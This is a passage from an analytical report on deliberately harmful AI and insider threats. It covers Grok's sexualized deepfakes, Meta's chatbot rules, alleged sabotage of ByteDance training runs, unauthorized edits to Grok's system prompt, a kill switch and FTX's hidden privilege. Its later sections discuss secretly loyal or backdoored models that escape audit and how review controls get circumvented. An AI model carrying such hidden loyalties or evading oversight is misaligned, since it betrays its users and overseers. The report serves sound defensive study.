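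The companies then restricted the tool in stages. They first limited Grok's image generation to paying accounts, and critics accused them of charging for abuse. X next said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, welcomed X's measures on 15 January but kept its investigation open. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make such images in the Grok app after the announcement. xAI also began hiring more safety staff.

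In July 2026, xAI sued a user it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images (Clubic, *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice*, 2026). The lawsuit fits the position Musk took in January that whoever writes the request is responsible for the image.

### Regulators and courts

Nearly a year after the surge, no regulator had announced a finding against X or xAI over the images. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, Ofcom has narrowed its case to X's duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content. It had found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could still see some pornography behind age checks. After X fixed this fault, which was not directly connected with Grok, Ofcom set aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content, without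 a finding either way. It planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine the provider up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The case is against the provider of X, and Ofcom (2026) noted in February that the UK's Online Safety Act is limited in how it applies to AI chatbots.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X has produced under this law and found that none assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". An auditor can read such reports without help from insiders. If a company leaves its most controversial product out of them, it either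 did not look for the danger or did not record it.

In France, prosecutors had been investigating X over its algorithms since July 2025, and they later added the deepfakes. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, according to AP's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026), and summoned Musk, who did not appear. In May, they handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Washington Examiner's *French authorities elevate Musk and X investigation to criminal inquiry* (2026) less exactly describes this step as nine criminal charges. Formal investigation would not be a conviction. In late August, the head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime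 section was calling for it in a forthcoming book, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026). Musk called the inquiry "politically motivated" in July 2025, before it covered the deepfakes.

In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp. and SpaceX, which had bought xAI that February. Their allegations go furthest on intent. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired report, the states accuse the companies of deliberately setting weak guardrails to draw users to a lagging product. They cite safety instructions for Grok to presume good faith and not to take the words "teenage" and "girl" as necessarily meaning a minor. They also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material, and that the clearinghouse could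 not act on 90% of them. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The scandal also contributed to the EU's nudification ban. The European Parliament announced in mid-January that it would push for such a ban, Eunews reports. The ban took effect only in December, so it does not determine whether Grok's makers broke the law at New Year. It also might not have covered much of what Grok produced. According to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, the clause on adults concerns realistic images of a person's intimate parts or of the person in sexually explicit activity, so a picture of a stranger in a bikini may well fall outside it.

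### Was the harm deliberate?

The best evidence that the company knowingly accepted the harm does not depend on unnamed sources. An xAI employee acknowledged the problem on 1 January and Musk commented on illegal content on 3 January, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate was still counting images on 8 January. Repairing a filter can take time, but the later limit to paying accounts shows that the company could cut off most users without one. The geographic exception is stronger evidence, because X decided after weeks of publicity to block these images only where they are illegal and to keep allowing them elsewhere. For sexualized images of adults who had not consented, Grok's image editing therefore meets the definition of a deliberately harmful AI system from early January at the latest.

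It is less clear what the companies knew before the surge. If the warnings reached someone who could have stopped the December release, Grok's case would match the earlier example of the photo editor, whose managers read the test report and released the product anyway. The published accounts don't establish whether they did. The Post's sources say that safety teams warned management at X, but xAI built the tool. Gold's source says that concerns reached Musk, but describes them as concerns about inappropriate content in general. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who appears in some of the images, says under her own name that Musk is "intimately involved" with Grok and that he showed her his messages to its engineers. She is also in a custody dispute with him. Dated messages between X's safety teams and the people who approved the release would show whether the warnings reached them in time.

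xAI's rules forbade such images of children, X removed some and suspended accounts, and neither news report suggests that anyone at either company wanted them. But staff had reportedly warned of this risk. Decision-makers knowingly accepted it if they received those warnings, and the release was negligent if they did not.

Vergnolle argues that the guardrails "were not missing by accident" and that the company removed them, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The view that the company had a choice is well supported. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a developer can scan an image for children and make the model more cautious, although this slows responses, takes more computing and causes some needless refusals.

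The motive is harder to establish. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. Grok's average daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days of December, and Musk boasted about its app store ranking. But the downloads alone don't show that the scandal was deliberate, because a company can profit from a scandal it did not plan.

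### Meta's written rules

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out the chatbot behavior that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. It permitted chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to describe a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also let chatbots write arguments that demean people because of their race, and produce false statements if they labeled them as false. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

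Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, and it removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with company policies. He said those policies prohibited content that sexualizes children, but acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently.

The passages in Meta's document were worked examples that separated acceptable from unacceptable replies to children, so at least the people who drafted them had thought about the question. An error is still possible, since someone could have approved the 200 pages without reading every example. The document shows what Meta permitted but not how often its chatbots talked to children in this way, whereas in the Grok case the public can count the images but does not know who approved the tool.

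A lack of staff cannot explain Meta's rules, because the company's lawyers, policy staff and an ethicist signed off on them. An auditor may learn from a signature only that a document went through the right offices. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised rules.

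## Insider sabotage: ByteDance's training runs and Grok's unauthorized instructions

In the cases of Volkswagen, Meta and Grok's image editing, several people took part in or approved the decision. But one person with the right access can alter an AI system without asking anyone. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of wrecking colleagues' training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. xAI twice blamed unapproved edits for changes in what Grok told the public.

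### A disputed sabotage at ByteDance

Tian Keyu interned on ByteDance's commercial technology team for three years, starting in 2021. *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), an essay published by the Chinese business news site 虎嗅, describes him as the team's longest-serving intern and notes that interns carried many of its projects. The team built models that generate images and video, and its members trained them on a shared pool of graphics processing units (GPUs).

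ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (申妈的朋友圈, 2026) reports that an internal notice of 5 November accused him of writing and altering code in June and July to attack the team's training runs out of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. By then, rumors on Chinese social media had put the losses in the millions of dollars and the number of affected GPUs above 8,000. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated" and said the intern had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models.

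Tian first told his side at length on a podcast in October 2026. He admitted stopping or stalling another intern's programs with a script he had OpenAI's language model GPT write. Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a long statement that contradicts him on most points. The main source on this statement is 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng. Its reporters checked the online profiles of three people who vouch for the statement by name and found that all three had been interns at ByteDance.

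| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to July 2024 |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack training runs | Stopped or stalled programs by hand, with a script | Altered software on the training machines so that the damage looked like random faults |
| What it affected | Research projects of one team | One intern's experiments | Two projects, LlamaGen and the larger video project Goku, and engineers who supported them |

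In all three accounts, Tian deliberately interfered with a colleague's work. The accounts differ on how much, and each side has an interest in its own version. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage in public, and Tian was raising money for a new company. The former colleagues say they lost months of work and want investors to know about it. Their version is the most detailed and cites internal records and code that ByteDance could confirm or refute. ByteDance had not commented on it by mid-October.

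The colleagues' statement also explains how sabotage could have lasted for months. Training on many GPUs often fails for innocent reasons. If a few machines malfunction, engineers have to rerun the job to test whether the hardware, data, settings or code is at fault. Intermittent faults are the hardest to trace. According to the statement, Tian attended the meetings where the team tried to trace them.

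On 30 July, a team member investigating another failure found altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day, the team found what it took to be sabotage code in Tian's personal directory. If this account is right, the team had records that pointed to Tian but had no reason to check them until someone found the altered code by chance.

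In the same statement, the colleagues also accuse Tian of misleading them about VAR, a project to build a new kind of image generator. Tian worked on the project and set up a version for the team to try. The colleagues say it was really PixArt, a model anyone could download, and that he took steps to keep them from noticing. Tian had not responded to this accusation when 凤凰网科技 published its report. If it is true, it resembles Volkswagen's conduct more closely than the sabotage does, because the people judging the system were shown something other than the product.

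Neither accusation quite fits the definition of a deliberately harmful AI system, because by all accounts the result was failed or delayed research rather than a model that harmed its users. The case still belongs in this report because an intern who can spoil a training run unnoticed for months could probably also plant a backdoor. A good backdoor would be harder to notice, since it would not make the model keep crashing.

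### What the court decided

At first, ByteDance left discipline to Tian's university. An unnamed person at ByteDance told 申妈的朋友圈 that the company went to court because Tian kept denying the attack, said that other interns had done it, and complained to the police about false rumors. Tian said on the podcast that he had never denied his conduct.

The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case in November 2024. According to TechNode, ByteDance demanded 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh, writing for Reuters, noted that Chinese companies rarely sue interns, especially for such a large sum.

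The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, for breach of contract. It rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技. Bloomberg saw a copy of a ruling and reported that Tian also had to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as three years of wages plus some legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum. He accepts the judgment. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

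So far, a court has found that Tian broke his contract. This finding is much narrower than the company's accusation and could change on appeal. Published accounts of the ruling do not include the judges' view of how long the tampering lasted or how much damage it did.

Tian's career has survived the case. His paper on VAR won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, within weeks of the lawsuit. By October 2026, investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company, at a valuation of $200 million. According to *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (杨, 2026), he told the podcast that the attention had been good for the business. A firm that relies on the threat of dismissal and a lawsuit to deter talented researchers may be overestimating how much those researchers have to lose.

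### Two changes to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users of X noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change and said that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. In his view, the system was working as it should, since users could read the prompts.

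He was right that openness led to the discovery. But by his own account, nothing had stopped one employee from changing what a public chatbot told its users about the company's owner. If users couldn't have read the prompt, the instruction would have been a crude form of secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular actor's interests.

The second incident came three months later, on 14 May, when Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other subjects. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", made early in the morning Pacific time, that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This time, the company did have a procedure, but it wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*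 (2025).

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It also promised new checks so that employees could not alter a prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. CNN reported that the company blamed a "rogue employee", but the words it quotes come from a reply that Grok generated, not from a company statement. CNN asked whether xAI had suspended or dismissed the employee and whether it would name them. The company did not answer before publication.

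There are good reasons to doubt xAI's account. Musk has repeatedly made the same claim about South Africa, and the February change protected his reputation, so both edits favored his views or interests. The company investigated itself and named nobody. If Musk or another senior person had asked for either change, xAI would have had an obvious motive to blame a subordinate.

None of this shows that Musk ordered anything. An employee who shared his opinions, or hoped to please him, might make the same edits unprompted, and Babuschkin's remark that the February employee made a change they "thought would help" fits that explanation. The May instruction was so clumsy that Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. This suggests haste and a lack of testing, but an executive could also have acted in haste. Records of who submitted each change and how the second one got past review would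 do much to settle the question.

### Davis Lu's kill switch

The main facts about Davis Lu are much better established, because a jury heard the evidence. According to the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer’s Computer Systems and Deleting Data*, Lu worked as a software developer for an Ohio-based company from 2007 to 2019. After a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and system access, he began sabotaging the company's systems. His code crashed servers and blocked logins, and he deleted colleagues' profile files.

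Lu also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. It activated the day he was dismissed in September 2019 and affected thousands of users worldwide. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In March 2025, a federal jury in Cleveland convicted Lu of intentionally damaging protected computers, an offense that carries up to ten years in prison.

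Prosecutors had unusually clear evidence of intent. The name of the kill switch was an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's register of accounts. Lu's search history showed that he had looked up how to gain more privileges, hide processes and delete files quickly. A grievance is the likely motive, because the sabotage followed his loss of status, but the conviction did not establish why he did it.

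The kill switch worked much like a backdoor in a model, and it was triggered when Lu's account was closed, a sensible precaution after a dismissal. An AI developer has the same problem, because closing a departing employee's account does not remove anything that person has already put into a model or its training data. Someone also needs to review the person's recent changes.

### What researchers know about insiders

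*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that most known insiders developed the inclination to do harm after they joined. Tian had been at ByteDance for about three years and Lu at his company for more than ten, so hiring checks would probably have caught neither. The paper also warns that personnel security, the practice of keeping trusted people trustworthy, is based largely on custom and limited evidence.

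In 2015, the psychologist Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers published an influential account of how employees become insider threats. They call this process the critical path. It starts with a predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules or serious conflict with others. Stressors follow, at work or at home. The person then behaves in ways that worry colleagues, and the organization ignores this or handles it so badly that the person's grievance grows. The risk rises as these things accumulate. Most people with a difficult temperament and a bad year at work never harm anyone, and a manager who intervenes well can stop someone from going further.

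Collections of past cases broadly support the later stages. In 2005, the US Secret Service and CERT, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, studied 49 cases of computer sabotage. Most of the attacks followed a bad event at work, and most of the saboteurs had already behaved in worrying ways on the job. Fewer than half still had authorized access at the time of the attack. But the study covered only people who had committed sabotage, so, like van Rooij and Fine's three scandals, it cannot show how many similar employees did not.

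Nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan drew lessons from failures at nuclear sites and other closely guarded places. One of their examples is Bruce Ivins, a US Army laboratory scientist whom the FBI identified as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before any trial. Ivins had kept his access to dangerous pathogens even after telling people about his disturbed state of mind. Bunn and Sagan warn organizations not to assume that background checks will screen out dangerous people, that colleagues will report warning signs, or that staff follow written security rules. These warnings apply at least as strongly to AI developers, which mostly lack the strict vetting and access rules of nuclear and biological facilities.

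### The critical path at ByteDance

Very little is known about Tian's predispositions. 虎嗅 emphasizes a note on one of his first-year programming assignments, which said he had used many tricks and hacks for efficiency. A writer who already knows the outcome can find a similar sign in almost anyone's past. Tian's years at ByteDance before 2024 would be more informative, but neither he nor the company has described any disciplinary trouble during that time.

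Tian and ByteDance both describe anger over computing resources, but Tian says he was never short of GPUs. In his account, another intern, who arrived in 2024, took over other people's resources and shut down their programs, mostly targeting colleagues who would not fight back. In 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), Tian recalls that one colleague neared the end of a working day without submitting any jobs, because the intern would just have stopped them. Asked whether he and this intern had done the same thing, Tian said no, because the other intern had administrator rights and acted more openly.

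The company was also under pressure. In January 2024, its chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that ByteDance had been slow to react to generative AI, Rogelberg reports. The former colleagues date the first sabotage to March and say that its target used no more than 100 GPUs, at a time when there was little competition for them. In April, they say, ByteDance decided to invest more in video generation and began to shift GPUs to Goku. The shift could have sharpened quarrels within the group, but if the colleagues are right, the sabotage had already begun. A dispute over resources would then explain the start of the sabotage less well than ByteDance implied in its notice.

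The next stage, worrying behavior by the future insider, does not appear in any of the public accounts. According to Tian, the other intern was the one openly behaving badly. An attentive manager would have had reason to worry about the group, but not about Tian in particular. If his colleagues are right that he attended the debugging meetings, his attendance would have looked like diligence.

Tian says that members of the group complained to their leader and that nothing changed. If true, this would be a serious failure of management, but the claim helps his defense and no one else has publicly confirmed it. It is also not quite what Shaw and Sellers had in mind, since the complaints were about someone else's conduct. ByteDance reacted quickly after the discovery. Tian recalls losing his access almost at once, and the company dismissed him in August.

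Of the four stages, only the stressor has support from more than one side, and the sides disagree about its details. Tian's explanation of his own conduct does not fill the gaps. He called it fighting violence with violence and a naive form of justice, but conceded that it was wrong. This is a neutralization because it presents the victim as deserving the harm, and Tian offered it only two years after the events.

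### Grievance and the power to act alone

Someone with a grievance has a reason to do harm but needs access to carry it out. Organizations create grievances and access in different ways, and the four incidents differ more in the grievance than in the access.

| Incident | Possible source of a grievance | What let one person act |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Quarrel over shared computing that, by Tian's account, a manager left unresolved | Staff could alter software on machines that others relied on, and nobody routinely checked for changes |
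| Grok, February 2025 | None reported; the employee reportedly meant to help | An employee could change the live prompt without asking anyone |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unknown | Someone could get around the review process |
| Lu, 2018–2019 | Loss of responsibilities and access | He kept enough access to plant code that affected every user |

Fairer treatment might have prevented some of this. A research group can publish rules for who gets computing time and appoint someone to settle disputes, and a company that demotes a developer can expect resentment and treat the person with care. These measures are worthwhile anyway, but they would not have prevented the February change to Grok, because by the company's account the employee had no grievance. They also do little against someone who acts from political conviction or on behalf of a foreign government.

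Limits on access work whatever an insider's motive, so they are the more dependable protection, and an outsider can check them more easily than the mood of a research group. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers confidentially tell regulators roughly how many people have each level of access to their most capable models and which sensitive operations need more than one person's authorization. It suggests confidentiality because a public description of the defenses would also help a malicious insider.

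### Requiring a second person's approval

Two-person approval requires a second person, who understands the system and did not write the change, to read each change and approve or reject it before it takes effect. The software blocks any change without this approval and records the names of the submitter and reviewer. Emergencies need a faster route, since a chatbot may be doing harm at night. A firm can let one engineer act immediately, provided that the system alerts others and someone reviews the change within hours.

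In February 2025, such a rule would at least have forced the xAI employee to persuade a colleague. In the May incident, someone got around xAI's existing review process, which shows how much such a rule depends on enforcement. A written rule won't stop a saboteur if the system still accepts unreviewed changes. Auditors can test this by asking an ordinary employee to try to push through a harmless change alone.

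At ByteDance, requiring approval for changes to the project's own code might not have been enough because, according to the former colleagues, the alterations were in software installed on the training machines. Catching this also requires a system that compares the running software with the approved version and raises an alarm if they differ. Research groups often resist such controls, with some reason, because they change their code many times a day and having a second person review every experiment would slow them badly. A sensible compromise might be to exempt small private experiments but require approval for shared machines, large training runs and anything that reaches the public.

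Two-person approval fails if the reviewer does not really read the change, colludes with the person submitting it, or cannot safely refuse it. Suppose a company's owner wants its chatbot to promote his political views and has an engineer submit the edit. The reviewer will probably approve it, and the log will show an ordinary change. The control therefore stops an employee acting alone but not a determined owner, although the log would make it harder to blame the employee afterward.

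Delaney and colleagues note that even leading developers do not claim they can stop the most capable insiders. They quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which the company says its current safeguards are not designed to handle "sophisticated insiders". The people in the cases above were far less sophisticated. Tian had a script that GPT wrote for him, Lu put his initials in the name of his kill switch, and users of X spotted the February 2025 edit to Grok by reading the prompt.

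## FTX and secretly loyal AI: a hidden privilege built by a small inner circle

Requiring a second person's approval might have stopped Davis Lu, but it does little when a company's owner and its chief programmers agree on a change, as they did at FTX. FTX was once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled Alameda Research, a hedge fund that traded on it. He told investors that Alameda was a customer like any other, but FTX's software let Alameda spend other customers' money. FTX collapsed in November 2022 when those customers tried to withdraw their money.

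### An exemption in the code

FTX let customers trade with borrowed money if they deposited collateral. When a customer's collateral fell too low, FTX's software automatically sold their positions. FTX advertised this to the public and to regulators as a way to limit risk.

Two US regulators, the SEC for securities and the CFTC for commodity trading, described in civil complaints how Alameda escaped these rules. The SEC's *Complaint* (2023) against Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, provides most of the dates. The CFTC's *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) explains more about the software. Both documents contain allegations, but the criminal case later confirmed the main ones.

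| | Other customers | Alameda |
|---|---|---|
| Account balance | Could not go below zero | Could go below zero, through code written around August 2019 and updated around May 2020 |
| Credit | No comparable credit line | An unofficial credit line that grew to more than $65 billion |
| Automatic liquidation | Applied to everyone | Fully exempt, through changes made around May and August 2020 |
| Checks before a trade | Software checked that the customer had the assets | No check, so orders went through faster |

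A few other accounts that Bankman-Fried controlled could also go below zero. The credit line was about twice the $32 billion at which investors valued FTX at its peak. According to the CFTC, after Alameda reached an earlier limit, Bankman-Fried had it raised to a level that Alameda was unlikely ever to exceed.

The SEC concedes that Singh and Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, did not originally write this code to take customers' money. Singh's code for negative balances at first applied to accounts that recorded money owed to FTX and were not used for trading. The privilege grew through a series of changes, some of them redundant, and nothing visibly went wrong after any of them. This is close to what Vaughan calls normalization of deviance, except that the people at FTX were also lying about what they had done.

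Alameda had a second source of customers' money that needed no special code. When FTX opened in May 2019, it had no suitable bank accounts of its own, so customers wired their dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled. Some of these accounts were in the name of a subsidiary called North Dimension, and Singh built it a website that did not mention Alameda. By mid-2022, Alameda owed more than $8 billion for these deposits alone. FTX eventually recorded the debt internally under the name of a person with no apparent connection to Alameda.

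In May 2022, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and Alameda's lenders demanded repayment. Alameda drew billions more from FTX to pay them. Strain explains these additional withdrawals well, but not why the fraud began, because both regulators allege that Alameda had been using customers' money since FTX opened.

### Who knew and who did not

The inner circle had four main members. Bankman-Fried made the decisions, Wang and Singh wrote the code, and Caroline Ellison, who became Alameda's co-chief executive in 2021, spent much of the money. Singh was a childhood friend of Bankman-Fried's brother. All four supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In the Bahamas, they shared a penthouse with other employees. They discussed important matters in restricted chat groups, and most messages at FTX and Alameda were automatically deleted after a set time.

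Members of the inner circle learned different things at different times. The SEC alleges that Singh knew from the start that Alameda received special treatment, but learned only around the summer of 2022 that it had taken billions. He stayed, and later withdrew millions from FTX, partly to buy a house. By then he had written part of the code, so he could hardly have reported the fraud without incriminating himself.

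Singh managed about 20 engineers, some of whom helped separate Alameda's debts from FTX's in the company's records in mid-2022. The complaint does not specify how much they understood. The CFTC alleges that only "a small circle of insiders" knew that Alameda was using customers' deposits. As late as July 2022, Bankman-Fried told The Wall Street Journal, "There are no parties that have privileged access."

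FTX also had an auditor, whom Singh deceived. In late 2021, the company was $50 million short of Bankman-Fried's goal of $1 billion in annual revenue. On his instructions, according to the SEC, Singh backdated transfers from another company to make up the difference and gave the auditor false documents. Participants in the word-game experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues were also most inclined to cheat when they had narrowly missed a goal.

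FTX had good rules on paper. An August 2021 policy at its Bahamian subsidiary required the company to keep customers' money separate from its own and required two signatures on customer accounts. But the second signature could come from another director or a senior manager, so two members of the inner circle could have satisfied the signature rule.

One part of the group apparently did keep customers' money separate. In October 2021, FTX's American affiliate bought a derivatives exchange registered with the CFTC, and the CFTC believes this exchange handled its customers' assets properly. This suggests that outside supervision made a difference even under the same owner. However, the CFTC had an interest in showing that its supervision had worked, and the exchange already had its own systems when the affiliate bought it.

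### The conviction and the appeals

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. Ellison, Wang and Singh pleaded guilty. At the sentencing, the judge said customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026).

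On 12 June 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction. It found that he had reassured customers while transferring billions of dollars for his own use and falsifying records to hide the transfers. The court also upheld an order that he forfeit $11 billion, according to ABI's legal summary, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026).

Bankman-Fried argued that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually be repaid. The court replied that prosecutors "did not need to prove intent to cause economic loss" (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). In the court's view, he defrauded customers the moment he moved their money, however strongly he believed that he might return it. By the same reasoning, a developer who secretly gives a model a harmful function has acted deliberately, even if they expect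 to remove it before anyone gets hurt.

Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon in the week of the ruling, as ABC News reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He has since asked the US Supreme Court to review the conviction and the forfeiture, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. A separate request for a new trial failed.

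### How the opportunity arose

In *When Business Breaks the Rules*, the criminologists Lord and Levi (2025) use FTX to argue that regulators should study how offenders organize a crime before deciding how to prevent it. They first ask what conditions the fraud required.

Part of their answer is economic. Venture capitalists invest in young companies in the hope of very large profits, and private companies in the United States do not have to undergo the public audits that listed ones do. People had begun buying cryptocurrencies as investments, in a volatile market with few established rules, and investors had grown used to very young founders with unusual backgrounds. FTX also had weak internal governance and moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas, where the securities regulator licensed it.

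These conditions lead to fraud only if someone notices the opportunity and can use it, and Bankman-Fried needed other people's skills to do so. Lord and Levi think that his colleagues either came to see the opportunity as he did or were susceptible to his influence. They point out that theories of corporate crime usually leave out how one person's idea becomes a group's project. They also suggest that Bankman-Fried and some of the others may have been convinced by their own justifications that they were doing nothing wrong.

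The hedge fund and the exchange were supposed to be separate to protect customers. Ellison's on-and-off romantic relationship with Bankman-Fried further weakened that separation. Lord and Levi propose that similar frauds require people with the right skills, a way to pool customers' money, and a lack of separation between parts of the business that should be independent. They think the particular personalities could have been different.

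Investors might have discovered the fraud if they had looked closely, but they trusted Bankman-Fried's reputation instead. Lord and Levi add that if he had been honest, nobody would have noticed the investors' lack of scrutiny. Like van Rooij and Fine's study of three scandals, their analysis includes no honest companies for comparison, and they accept that other researchers need to test their proposals against more cases. They also warn that calling a company's oversight "lax" can become circular if the main evidence of laxity is that a fraud took place.

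The lack of a public audit explains less than they imply. FTX gave investors audited financial statements, which, according to the SEC, were misleading because they left out Alameda's credit line. Requiring such audits would not have helped much if the auditor had still relied on documents from Singh. An auditor who compared Alameda's account settings with those of other large customers would have had a much better chance of finding the exemption.

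Lord and Levi discuss several remedies, including stricter audit rules for private companies and secure, anonymous ways for employees to report concerns. They acknowledge that whistleblower protections have had mixed results. At FTX, reports would also have needed to reach someone other than Bankman-Fried or his friends.

### From a privileged account to a loyal model

Like FTX, many AI developers have grown quickly on investors' money, in a new market with unsettled rules and under founders with a great deal of control. An inner circle at such a company could build a hidden privilege for one person or organization into a model, much as FTX's inner circle built one for Alameda into the exchange's software.

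*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor without the knowledge of the model's operators, auditors or users. It calls this actor the principal. Secrecy is essential to the definition. If a developer publishes an instruction for its chatbot to recommend the company's own products, customers can object or go elsewhere, and regulators can intervene.

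Secret loyalties differ in how much the model has to work out for itself. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes basic backdoors from sophisticated secret loyalties, which lead a model to pursue someone's interests persistently and across many situations. FTX's exemption was closer to a basic backdoor, because it gave one account a fixed set of advantages. A model with a sophisticated loyalty would be more like a corrupt employee who looks for new ways to help Alameda.

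The FTX exemption was also easier to find than a loyalty in a model would be. Anyone who could read the exchange's code could have found the setting that let Alameda run a negative balance. A model learns most of its behavior from data, so a secret loyalty may not be visible in its code. Researchers have trained simple secret loyalties into publicly available models, and auditors who could examine only the models' answers failed to detect them.

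Intent can be just as hard to establish. The position paper mentions a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This was xAI's Grok 4, which looked up Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said the behavior was unintended, and if so, the model had a bias toward its owner that nobody had planned.

A secret loyalty has to benefit someone, and the position paper argues that this gives defenders a starting point they lack when a model develops bad goals by accident. An auditor can list the people and organizations with the most to gain and test whether the model treats them differently from comparable ones.

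### When the person in charge is the threat

The position paper lists an AI company executive as a possible principal. Banerjee and Aarne name insiders as one of the main threats to a model's integrity, along with states, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents. Executives and technical leads are the most dangerous insiders because of what their jobs already allow them to do.

Executives and technical leads have unusual access. A technical lead may be able to reach the training systems directly, and may work with versions of a model that lack the usual safeguards. An executive without this access can usually get it by asking. They also have the authority to override controls. If a company requires a review of every change to how it trains its main model, the chief executive can declare one project exempt because of a deadline, and is also the boss of the security staff who would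 have to object.

Finally, senior people could ask staff to work in a small team and tell nobody else without the request seeming strange, because AI companies keep many legitimate projects secret from most of their own staff. If a junior researcher asked for the same thing, colleagues would want to know who had approved it.

Building a hidden privilege takes technical skill as well as authority. Bankman-Fried directed the changes at FTX, but Wang and Singh programmed them. Likewise, a chief executive who has never trained a large model would need a technical lead to do it, and a technical lead might need an executive to prevent questions. At most companies, the smallest group able to build a secretly loyal AI would therefore probably have at least two members, unless the person in charge is also an expert.

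Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, tamper-proof records, and programs to detect insider threats. These measures restrain executives only if the executives cannot switch them off. For example, any exemption from review could automatically alert an independent board member and an outside auditor. An executive could still act quickly in an emergency but could not keep the exemption secret. This would not work at a company like FTX, where the founder had a majority stake and nobody inside could challenge him.

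### The number of accomplices

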